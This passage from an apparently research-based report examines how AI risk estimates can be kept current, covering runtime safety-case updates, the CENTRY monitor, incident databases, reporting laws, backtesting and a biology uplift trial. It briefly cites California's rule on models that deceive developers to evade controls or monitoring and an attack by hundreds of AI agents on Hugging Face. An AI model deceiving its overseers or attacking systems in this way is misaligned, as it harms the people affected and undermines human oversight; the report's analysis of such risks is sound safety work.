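Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, go further and update the argument while the system is running. Their example is a program that detects traffic cones for a self-driving car. Each claim in the safety case gets three numbers that add up to 1. If r observations support the claim and s count against it, these are:

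belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

In testing, the program found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and colleagues then add some uncertainty by hand, for instance because they may not know enough about the quality of the test data.

On the road, a monitor measures the share of nearby cones the program misses in each video frame and records a violation if that share is above a set limit. Confidence in the claim rises gradually while there are no violations and drops immediately when one occurs. Ordinary statistical updating would react far more slowly, since one more failure among some 2,400 test results would lower confidence by only 0.04 percentage points.

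That quick response would be valuable when a new kind of AI system starts to fail in unfamiliar ways. But Herd and colleagues have demonstrated the method only in a driving simulator, where the exact position of every cone is available to the software. Nobody has equivalent data for a chatbot, because the developer usually can't tell whether a reply helped a criminal. Confidence would therefore rise after a period with no detected violations, even if the monitor had missed some.

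The resulting number also isn't a probability of harm. Herd and colleagues deliberately depart from the usual rules of probability to make the penalty large enough, so an analyst couldn't simply enter the result into a Monte Carlo simulation. More generally, Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases don't aim to estimate how likely or severe a risk is, and argue that safety cases should draw on risk models, not replace them. A violation could still be a good reason to revise the risk model.

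### CENTRY

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose estimating a deployed AI system's risk continually from its behaviour. CENTRY is a separate program with access only to the system's inputs and outputs. It predicts the next interaction, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimates of three hidden quantities: the risks from the system's data, its hardware, and its model or algorithm. When an estimate exceeds its maximum, or "risk budget", CENTRY changes the system's set-up.

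Banerjee and Raju give the example of an assistant that provides doctors with information about medicines. A doctor asks about using two medicines together, and the assistant replies that no special review or monitoring is needed. Based on the assistant's earlier behaviour, CENTRY had given a 4% probability to such a confident answer without a source or a suggestion to check. It converts this into a "surprise" score:

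surprise = −ln(0.04) ≈ 3.2

The threshold for further investigation is 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%. CENTRY then calculates risk ratings of 0.977 for the data, 0.011 for the hardware and 0.036 for the model. The data rating is far above its limit of 0.3, so CENTRY disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. CENTRY predicts that these changes will reduce the data rating to about 0.02.

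Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers for illustration, including the hidden estimates that produce the 0.977. The example therefore shows how the calculation works but provides no evidence that CENTRY would find the true cause. They acknowledge that they have not tested CENTRY on large AI systems or benchmark datasets. One test they propose is to degrade a system's data on purpose and check that the data rating rises while the other two stay fairly stable.

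CENTRY relies on several assumptions. The program must have access to all the relevant inputs and outputs, and permission to change the system's data, hardware or model. The three hidden risks must change more slowly than the interactions. They must also affect behaviour in ways that CENTRY can distinguish, and this assumption may fail if bad data and a bad model lead to the same kind of answer.

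Some of these assumptions are least plausible when the technology changes. A developer can replace a model overnight, so the risk may change suddenly. CENTRY needs records from experiments and past incidents to learn which behaviour points to which cause, and a new kind of system will have few of these. Banerjee and Raju prove a limit on the average time CENTRY takes to detect a lasting rise in risk, but the proof assumes that the program knows how the hidden risk will develop from the moment the change begins. In a real change of paradigm, analysts would still be trying to find this out.

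The division into data, hardware and model also leaves out much of what made the Hugging Face attack possible. Banerjee and Raju call this division a deliberately restricted first approximation and say it could be extended to human oversight, outside tools and interactions among several AI systems. For now, CENTRY is best seen as a design for a warning system. Its ratings run from 0 to 1 and can't be converted into deaths or dollars without further evidence, but analysts could treat a sudden rise as a sign that a row in their register needs checking.

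### Who would maintain the estimates

Someone has to watch for the triggers, keep the register up to date and rebuild a risk model when its structure fails. This work has received little attention. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) covers the stages of risk management from planning to mitigation, but leaves out monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable. Participants in the 2026 workshop worried that risk modelling and AI evaluation have too few resources to keep up with new risks.

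Some participants thought developers should at least build the basic risk models, and that outside evaluators should then use independent information to check, challenge or extend them. Touzet and colleagues outline a similar arrangement, in which regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The workshop paper adds that an organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't later audit that developer.

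Developers are well placed to notice when an estimate is out of date, because they know about new training methods months before anyone else and can see how people use their systems. But they also have the most to lose from a higher estimate, so it would make sense to let an outside body declare that a trigger for revision has occurred, even if the developer then does most of the revising.

That body would need information that developers may be reluctant to share. A detailed attack scenario could help attackers, and a company that reveals a danger before it has a remedy may face lawsuits or bad publicity. Workshop participants suggested publishing the broad findings and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith.

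Several participants liked the idea of an organisation similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Independent groups build their own climate models, and the panel combines their results in one assessment. For AI, this would fit well with keeping several risk models, because no single company or institute would control the estimate.

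Jackson and colleagues write that the IPCC's reliance on consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of the projections. AI companies and their governments would have strong commercial and political reasons to apply similar pressure. The IPCC's schedule would also be too slow for AI, because it publishes its main assessments several years apart and an AI risk estimate can go out of date in months.

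A small, specialised body could probably revise estimates much faster, but the workshop participants expected that it might struggle to win trust or get the information it needs. They expected broad participation to bring legitimacy, but also to slow agreement and create more openings for political pressure. They concluded that different decisions may need different institutions.

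## What incident records can and cannot show

Counting AI incidents is one way to check whether a risk estimate is out of date, but the count can rise even if AI has not become more dangerous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives 233 documented AI incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. Most of these cases come from news stories, so the count also depends on how many people use AI and how much journalists write about it. An analyst who raised every risk estimate by 55% would probably be wrong.

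### How a case gets into a database

The figures 233 and 362 come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether to include it. They group reports about the same event into one incident. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, by its founder (McGregor, 2026). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that editors added 148 incidents from May to July, which brought the numbering to 1,618. Atherton had counted 108 new incidents from November 2025 to January 2026.

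A small group of people submits most of the reports in the database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions. If a few of the most active contributors stopped submitting, the number of recorded incidents could fall without any change in AI.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger monitor. In November 2026 it listed about 18,935 incidents and "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Software gathers news stories in many languages and uses language models to select those that describe an incident or hazard. This method finds cases that English-speaking volunteers would miss, but it inflates the total. Mengesha and colleagues explain that articles about one event can be counted as separate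 incidents if they appear more than four days apart, and that some entries are general articles about a problem.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to sort them by severity, cause and type of risk, among other things. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When choosing a risk level under the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models agreed with the experts' joint answer less often than chance would predict.

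The MIT team then rewrote the instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications. But the team had used the same ten incidents to revise the instructions, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do on new incidents. The team plans a larger test.

AI companies also publish reports on people who misuse their systems, such as Anthropic's 2025 account of the Chinese espionage campaign. These can include details that no journalist could find, for example how much of the work the AI did. But a case appears only if the company notices it and decides to publish it, and companies' own monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yan and colleagues that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in cloud services for generative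 AI.

Mandatory reporting can produce far more complete records, but it is rare. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days, and to report the total distance driven each year.

Without such a rule, a case has to pass six filters before it appears in a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, record it and pass the record on to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user can pass all six within a day, but if a credit-scoring system penalises some postcodes in a country where few people speak English, the harm may go undetected or never be traced to AI.

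Small changes in the filters compound, like small changes in the steps of an attack. If the share of cases that pass each filter rises from 50% to 60%, the database records three times as many cases with no increase in harm.

A count of zero is also weak evidence of safety. If a database records 2% of incidents of some kind and has none for a year, as many as 150 could still have occurred, at 95% confidence.

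### From counts to rates

Three quantities determine the number of recorded incidents:

recorded incidents = incidents per use × exposure × share recorded

Exposure is the amount of use, and the last term is the share of incidents that people detect and report and that editors include. The AI Index figures fit very different histories, depending on what happened to exposure and recording between 2024 and 2025:

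| Exposure | Share recorded | Incidents per use |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 55% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | Down 22% |
| Doubled | Doubled | Down 61% |
| Doubled | Halved | Up 55% |

The share of incidents that gets recorded could plausibly have risen or fallen. Journalists have become more interested in AI, but editors can fall behind when submissions pile up. Yearly totals also keep changing because editors continue to add cases from past years, as Our World in Data notes in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). In a 2025 roundup, Atherton also mentions events that surfaced late. The most recent months therefore tend to look safer than they were.

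The OECD offers a partial correction on its website, noting that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using the share adjusts for growing media attention, but not for growing use of AI. More news about AI companies' stock prices would also lower the share, even if AI were no safer.

Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate exposure directly. They start with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. In their main example, they want to know how many conversations in which Americans tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm lead the chatbot to encourage the user or fail to discourage them.

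The databases were little help in estimating how the number of harmful conversations had changed. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but two of the 12 were broad accounts that covered thousands of conversations. Depending on how one reads those two accounts, the number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

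They turned instead to figures from OpenAI, which had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had also published ratings of its models' replies. From these, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were inadequate about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% of the time in August and September, and 8% of the time after that. They applied these figures to all chatbots:

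| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, each conversation became much safer while the total number of harmful replies rose by two-thirds. This illustrates why exposure matters, but the evidence for the improvement is thin. The number of conversations appears in both the harm estimate and the exposure estimate, so it mostly cancels out, and the drop from 60% to 33% comes from OpenAI's ratings of its own models. If companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, improved more slowly, the estimate is too optimistic.

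Trends in deliberate attacks are even harder to identify from incident records. Mengesha and colleagues also tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams but couldn't classify the trend in either, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts go unreported. Public records therefore can't supply the success rates used in a risk model like SaferAI's.

### A comparison with self-driving cars

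California's rule made it possible to check a news-based database against much better data. In a study presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow an idea from epidemiology. Health agencies in the COVID-19 pandemic couldn't count infections accurately, so they classified outbreaks by phase and matched their response to the phase. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

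- **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded a case, though some may have happened.
- **Rare occurrence:** cases appear now and then, at a very low rate.
- **Rapid expansion:** incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist yet.
- **Endemic and unmitigated:** the rate has settled at a high level.
- **Endemic and mitigated:** cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
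- **Rare and mitigated:** controls work well, and the few remaining cases do little damage.

The researchers collected 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025. They used a set of rules to assign each month to a phase, based on how the level of incidents compared with the average and whether it was rising. They then applied the same rules to the collisions that companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) since January 2019.

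The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded as many as 22 collisions. The two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, and shifting one series by a few months to allow for late reporting raised it to at most 0.2.

The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

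κ = (15.3% − 9.7%) ÷ (100% − 9.7%) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the database gave almost no information about the phase in the DMV data. The exact kappa needs checking because the paper reports 85 overlapping months, but its dates span only 74.

Part of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 54% of the overlapping months, so the rules put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. California had at least one collision every month, so the DMV data could never be in that phase. But even in the other months, the phases matched only about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth by chance.

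Change-point detection gave a similar result. It found five change points in the DMV data and three in the database, but only two coincided. The other three in the DMV data, in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, did not appear in the database. They probably reflect the pandemic and the troubles of the robotaxi company Cruise.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly level while the rate per million miles fell. But with so few incidents, the decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the figures do not establish whether the cars were becoming safer.

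Abraham and colleagues then read the incident reports as an expert panel might. They set aside Tesla's cars, because a human driver supervises those, and concentrated on California. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that the risk depends mainly on how far the cars drive. They looked for reports that marked a change in the scale of driving and found three:

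- In February 2016, the database's earliest incident with a Waymo car marked the arrival of self-driving risk in California.
- In June 2022, a crash showed that Cruise had begun to operate there on a larger scale.
- In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the company left the market.

According to the researchers, these events match two of the most important boundaries in the DMV data, those around the period of highest risk. The match is approximate, since the nearest change points are in December 2021 and August 2023. The test also wasn't blind, because the people who did the reading had the DMV data.

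Still, the reading revealed something the statistics had missed, because a person who knows the industry can tell a minor crash from the arrival of a new fleet. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it found changes in the amount of driving, not in the danger per mile. An analyst could use such a reading to update the exposure in a risk model, but would need other evidence for the success or failure rates.

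There is no official record of deepfake incidents to check against. The researchers analysed 296 incidents and estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. After they adjusted for exposure and for public interest in deepfakes, the adjusted count rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months. The raw count didn't surge until 2023, so the adjustment might have given an earlier warning. But GitHub popularity is a weak measure of use, since a criminal can run a deepfake program thousands of times without visiting the site again.

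The choice of phase also depended on judgement. The six-phase rules classified the years after March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues called them "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the overall risk. A regulator might respond differently to the two labels.

### When the technology changes

A database needs stable categories to show a trend, but AI systems keep changing. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of categories based on technical methods and designed before transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Most current incidents would end up under "other". New categories solve this but make old and new figures hard to compare. Suppose incidents under "chatbot" fall from 100 to 60 in a year, while a new category, "agent", starts at 70. The total has risen by 30%, but someone looking only at the chatbot figures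 would see an improvement. Some of the "agents" may also be last year's chatbots with new tools.

It helps to keep the original reports and reclassify them all whenever the categories change. Language models make this practical, and the MIT team plans to reclassify the whole AI Incident Database with its improved instructions. But a report from 2023 may lack the details that a category from 2026 requires.

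Reports of new incidents can lack the detail needed to update a risk model. An analyst needs to know which version of an AI model was involved, which tools it had and how much it did without supervision, but often learns from a news story only that somebody used "AI". Official forms also differ in the details they cover. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems covers a product's identification and software version, while the OECD's framework also covers how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted.

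When AI agents are involved, even the number of incidents is uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues ask how to count harm from one model in many separate deployments. An attack by hundreds of agents, like the one on Hugging Face, could be counted as one incident or several hundred.

It is often unclear whether AI played any part in an incident. Someone who falls for a phishing email sees the email but not how it was written. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 successful phishing attacks every year, and the share that use AI rises from 20% to 80%. If investigators recognise AI in a tenth of those cases, the number of recorded AI incidents rises from 20 to 80 a year, but the public is no worse off, because AI has only replaced other ways of writing the emails. Mengesha and colleagues therefore say that a full analysis has to subtract any harm that AI displaces.

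An analyst would measure the uplift by comparing attackers who use AI with attackers who don't. The second group is disappearing, as Jackson and colleagues expect, and comparisons with it can become misleading well before it is gone. Suppose there are 100 criminal groups. Without AI, the skilled half succeed 10% of the time and the unskilled half 4%. AI adds two percentage points for any group that uses it. If a random half of the groups use AI, they succeed 9% of the time and the others 7%, so the comparison gives the correct two-point uplift.

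A few years later, only ten unskilled groups still work without AI. They succeed 4% of the time, while the other 90 groups average 9.3%. The apparent uplift is now 5.3 points, although AI helps each group as much as before. Analysts who want a baseline for later years should therefore record both attackers' skill and their use of AI, while enough groups still work without it.

Incident reports also arrive late. In the ICML study, self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the database. In that time, a language model developer may well replace the system involved in an incident.

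### What the law requires companies to report

New laws oblige some companies to report serious incidents to governments:

| Law | Who must report | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | August 2026, with the main high-risk requirements postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | August 2025 |
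| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | New York State | January 2027 |

The AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk because of how they are used, for example in medical devices or recruitment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but that this year's amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. It adds that companies usually report to national authorities, but that a company building a system on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office instead.

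The EU's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights, but not near misses. Companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days for most other cases.

General-purpose model developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice must report much of the detail that news stories lack. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), their incident reports must name the model, describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. They must report a cybersecurity breach within five days.

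An incident report doesn't always lead to action. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the AI Act explicitly requires authorities to respond to serious incidents, for example with a recall, only when they involve high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission can decide whether to intervene.

California requires reports of "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters), tampering with the weights, and loss of control, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. An attack by AI agents that only damaged a company's computers therefore wouldn't be reportable as loss of control.

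One part of the definition doesn't require harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. These reports may be the most valuable kind for analysts of loss of control, because they could reveal a growing danger before anyone gets hurt. New York adopted California's definition, though an earlier version of its law had tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

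Most other countries have no such rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for provisions on serious incidents and found 27 that require or recommend some kind of reporting, and 78 confirmed gaps. Australia and the United Kingdom each had more than 40 provisions on AI governance but only two on incident reporting.

Mengesha and colleagues don't expect the compulsory reporting laws in the EU and the two US states to add much to the public data. They point out that none of these laws require the authorities to publish the reports, and that the EU's reports go to different bodies with no duty to combine them. The laws also define reportable incidents as rare and severe events, so there will be few cases from which to estimate a rate.

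### Confidential reports on the aviation model

Less serious incidents are more common, and a company may be willing to describe them if it doesn't fear the consequences. Aviation works partly this way. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI.

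The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wants the United States to set up a national incident database. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reports of near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Abraham and colleagues also suggest protection from liability for companies that disclose near misses.

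Fear of lawsuits is probably the main obstacle to companies reporting incidents. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a company's honest account of what went wrong could be used against it in court. He cites a March 2026 case in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. The Future Society argues that participation could instead help a company in court by showing that it had learned from other companies' failures. That may be true for careful companies, but if a company reported a fault and didn't repair it, the report would be strong evidence against it.

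Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements could burden companies and produce little useful information. He would rather focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. McGregor would start with security incidents, because governments and companies have long shared information about software flaws. In June 2026, members of Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that would define the kinds of AI incident and prepare for federal reporting.

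Confidential reports would be most useful for finding missing scenarios, since a single near miss can reveal a path to harm that no analyst had listed. To estimate rates, analysts would also need to know how much the systems were used, as with the distances that self-driving companies report in California. Even then, if one developer reported many near misses and another reported none, nobody outside the companies could tell whether the second had safer agents or lawyers who were more cautious about reporting.

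## Testing estimates against what happened

Analysts can also backtest a whole risk model by working out what it would have predicted for a past period and comparing that with what happened. Insurers can do this for floods because they have long flood records. Nobody appears to have done it for a published model of catastrophic AI risk. Jackson and colleagues write that the field lacks this kind of check because the catastrophes haven't happened and near misses are poorly documented. SaferAI has said it hasn't yet compared its nine cyber models with real incident data, although it plans to.

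Cyberattacks are a natural place to start testing, because they happen every day and cause losses that can be measured in dollars. But participants in the 2026 workshop pointed out that estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. A fair test also needs data that the modellers haven't already used. Barrett and colleagues, who built SaferAI's cyber models, based their estimates of risk without AI on historical rates. If those estimates matched data from the same years, it would show little more than that the rates had been copied correctly.

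### A tenfold prediction and the FBI's loss figures

Murray and colleagues propose a test in which a predicted tenfold rise that doesn't happen is a reason to review the risk model. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes yearly loss figures that suit this test. The losses up to 2024 are from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), and the 2025 total is from Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

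| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Suppose an analyst had predicted at the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that AI would raise these losses tenfold within three years. The losses only doubled, so the analyst would need to review the risk model.

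Blaming AI for the doubling would be just as hasty. Losses had grown faster in the two years before ChatGPT than they have since. They grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2024, and another year at that rate would have brought them to $21.1 billion, almost exactly the 2025 figure. AI may still have had an effect, because criminals may have been using it in 2023 and 2024, in which case its effect is already part of the trend.

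Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) reports that complaints fell slightly in 2024, from about 880,000 to 860,000. Because total losses grew, the average loss per complaint rose from about $14,000 to $19,000. AI might have made scams more convincing, or scammers might have picked richer victims. In 2025, most of the growth in losses came from an increase in complaints, to more than one million. That increase could mean more crime or more people willing to report it.

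A large error in one scenario can also go unnoticed in the total. SaferAI's baseline for ransomware attacks on small companies is $102 million a year. A tenfold increase would add about $0.9 billion, or 4% of the FBI's total for 2025. Fraud accounts for 85% of that total, and the total's growth rate routinely changes by more than 4 percentage points from one year to the next.

Losses for a single type of crime allow a better test. The FBI doesn't list ransomware among the ten costliest crimes of 2025, and the tenth, credit card and cheque fraud, cost $282 million. Ransomware losses of $1 billion would have ranked fifth, so a tenfold increase should have been visible. However, most of the damage in SaferAI's scenario is the victim's recovery costs, which a company may leave out when it reports a ransom to the FBI. Many companies won't report the attack at all.

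The FBI has also begun to count crimes that involve AI. It recorded $893 million in losses from these crimes for 2025, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and warned that the true figure could be higher. Even a perfect count would include crimes that the same people would have committed without AI.

Analysts could make SaferAI's test much stronger by publishing, before the year begins, the losses they expect in one category with AI and the losses they would expect without it. They should also name the source they will use to check actual losses. If losses then stay low, the risk model may still be partly right, because attackers may have adopted AI more slowly than expected or defenders may have improved. The analysts would have to find out which factor they had misjudged.

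### When nothing happens for years

Backtesting is far harder for harms that may never have occurred. Suppose one risk model puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1% and another puts it at 3%. Ten years then pass without one. The probability of ten quiet years is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 if the yearly risk is 1%

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74 if the yearly risk is 3%

Someone who started out thinking the two models were equally likely would now give the lower estimate a 55% chance of being right. The evidence would favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1 only after about 147 quiet years.

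A quiet record can still set an upper limit on the risk, by the same 3/n rule that applies to accident-free reactor-years. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this chance to 5% gives the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After ten years without an event, the upper bound on the yearly risk is therefore about 30% (26% by the exact formula).

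Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound of this kind. The bound is loose, because thirty years without a catastrophic attack would be compatible with a yearly risk of almost 10%. The median expert in the 2025 biorisk study estimated 0.3%, and establishing a limit that low would take 1,000 years without such an attack.

The formula also assumes the risk was the same in all n years. Suppose AI systems able to coach a novice through laboratory work have existed for only the last six months of those 30 years. The full record still sets an upper limit on the risk from people who work without such systems. For people who use them, n is only half a year, so the upper limit is 3 ÷ 0.5, or six attacks a year. If developers introduce a fundamentally new kind of system every two years, n restarts from zero each time, and the limit never drops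 below 1.5 attacks a year. Analysts can include the older evidence at a reduced weight, but then the limit depends on the weight they choose.

Near misses can provide evidence much faster because there are more of them. Suppose that, under both epidemic models, one near miss in 200 turns into a catastrophe. The 1% model predicts two near misses a year and the 3% model six. If six occur in the first year, that evidence favours the 3% model by about 13 to 1.

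The one-in-200 figure is the weak point, because near misses alone can't test it. The Hugging Face attack, for example, was arguably a near miss for an attack by AI agents on a hospital or a power company. But nobody knows whether one in ten such attacks would lead to a disaster or one in 10,000, and the fraction could change when developers give agents new tools. Analysts would then need new evidence for the one-in-200 figure, even if they had an excellent record of near misses.

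### The 2026 biology trial

It may be possible to test part of a risk model even when nobody can test the whole. Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomised trials to do this, an approach they consider underexplored. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a physical biology laboratory.

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions for the tasks, and the virus they tried to produce was a harmless stand-in. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

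The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. At 95% confidence, the results are compatible with anything from language models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

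The trial was less informative than planned because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore much better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

The partial results suggest a moderate effect. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The group with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial ended, so it deserves less weight than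 the main result.

In a misuse model, the trial informs only one risk factor, the chance that a novice who already has a laboratory and the right materials can do the laboratory work. It doesn't measure how many people would try, whether they could get the materials, or how many people an attack would kill. It measures even that one factor only partly, because participants worked on separate, partly simplified tasks and never had to carry out the whole process. The results also provide little evidence about how much AI helps trained biologists.

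### What forecasters expected from the trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. The table shows each group's median forecast.

| | Success with internet only | Success with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
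| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In a risk model that multiplies its factors, replacing the 27% with 5.2% would cut the estimated risk by four-fifths. The forecasters' own median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and more of them left their estimate unchanged than lowered it. The smaller change is reasonable because their estimate also covered laboratory accidents and skilled attackers, and AI systems will be more capable in 2028 than they were in the trial.

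Parry and colleagues also reported that the median outbreak estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with language models and 5% without. Researchers who repeat the trial will therefore have a prediction of how much such a result should change the estimate, made before anyone had a reason to explain the result away.

The trial is already overdue for a repeat. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to a co-author who discussed its lessons for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, but the co-author thinks finding skilled people to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. He proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check the cheaper benchmark tests that developers run on each new model. Medical trials also lag behind new models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*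 (2026) finds that the median randomised trial tested a model that had come out 21 months earlier.

Quicker experiments tend to leave out laboratory work. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. An analyst who applied this figure to laboratory work would probably overestimate the risk, so planning and laboratory work should be separate factors in a risk model.

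Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but it also mentioned the small sample and a significant outlier, which are reasons to call the trial inconclusive. A trial too small to detect an effect can't show that the effect is absent, and a developer about to release a model has an obvious interest in concluding that it is.

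### Scoring short-term forecasts

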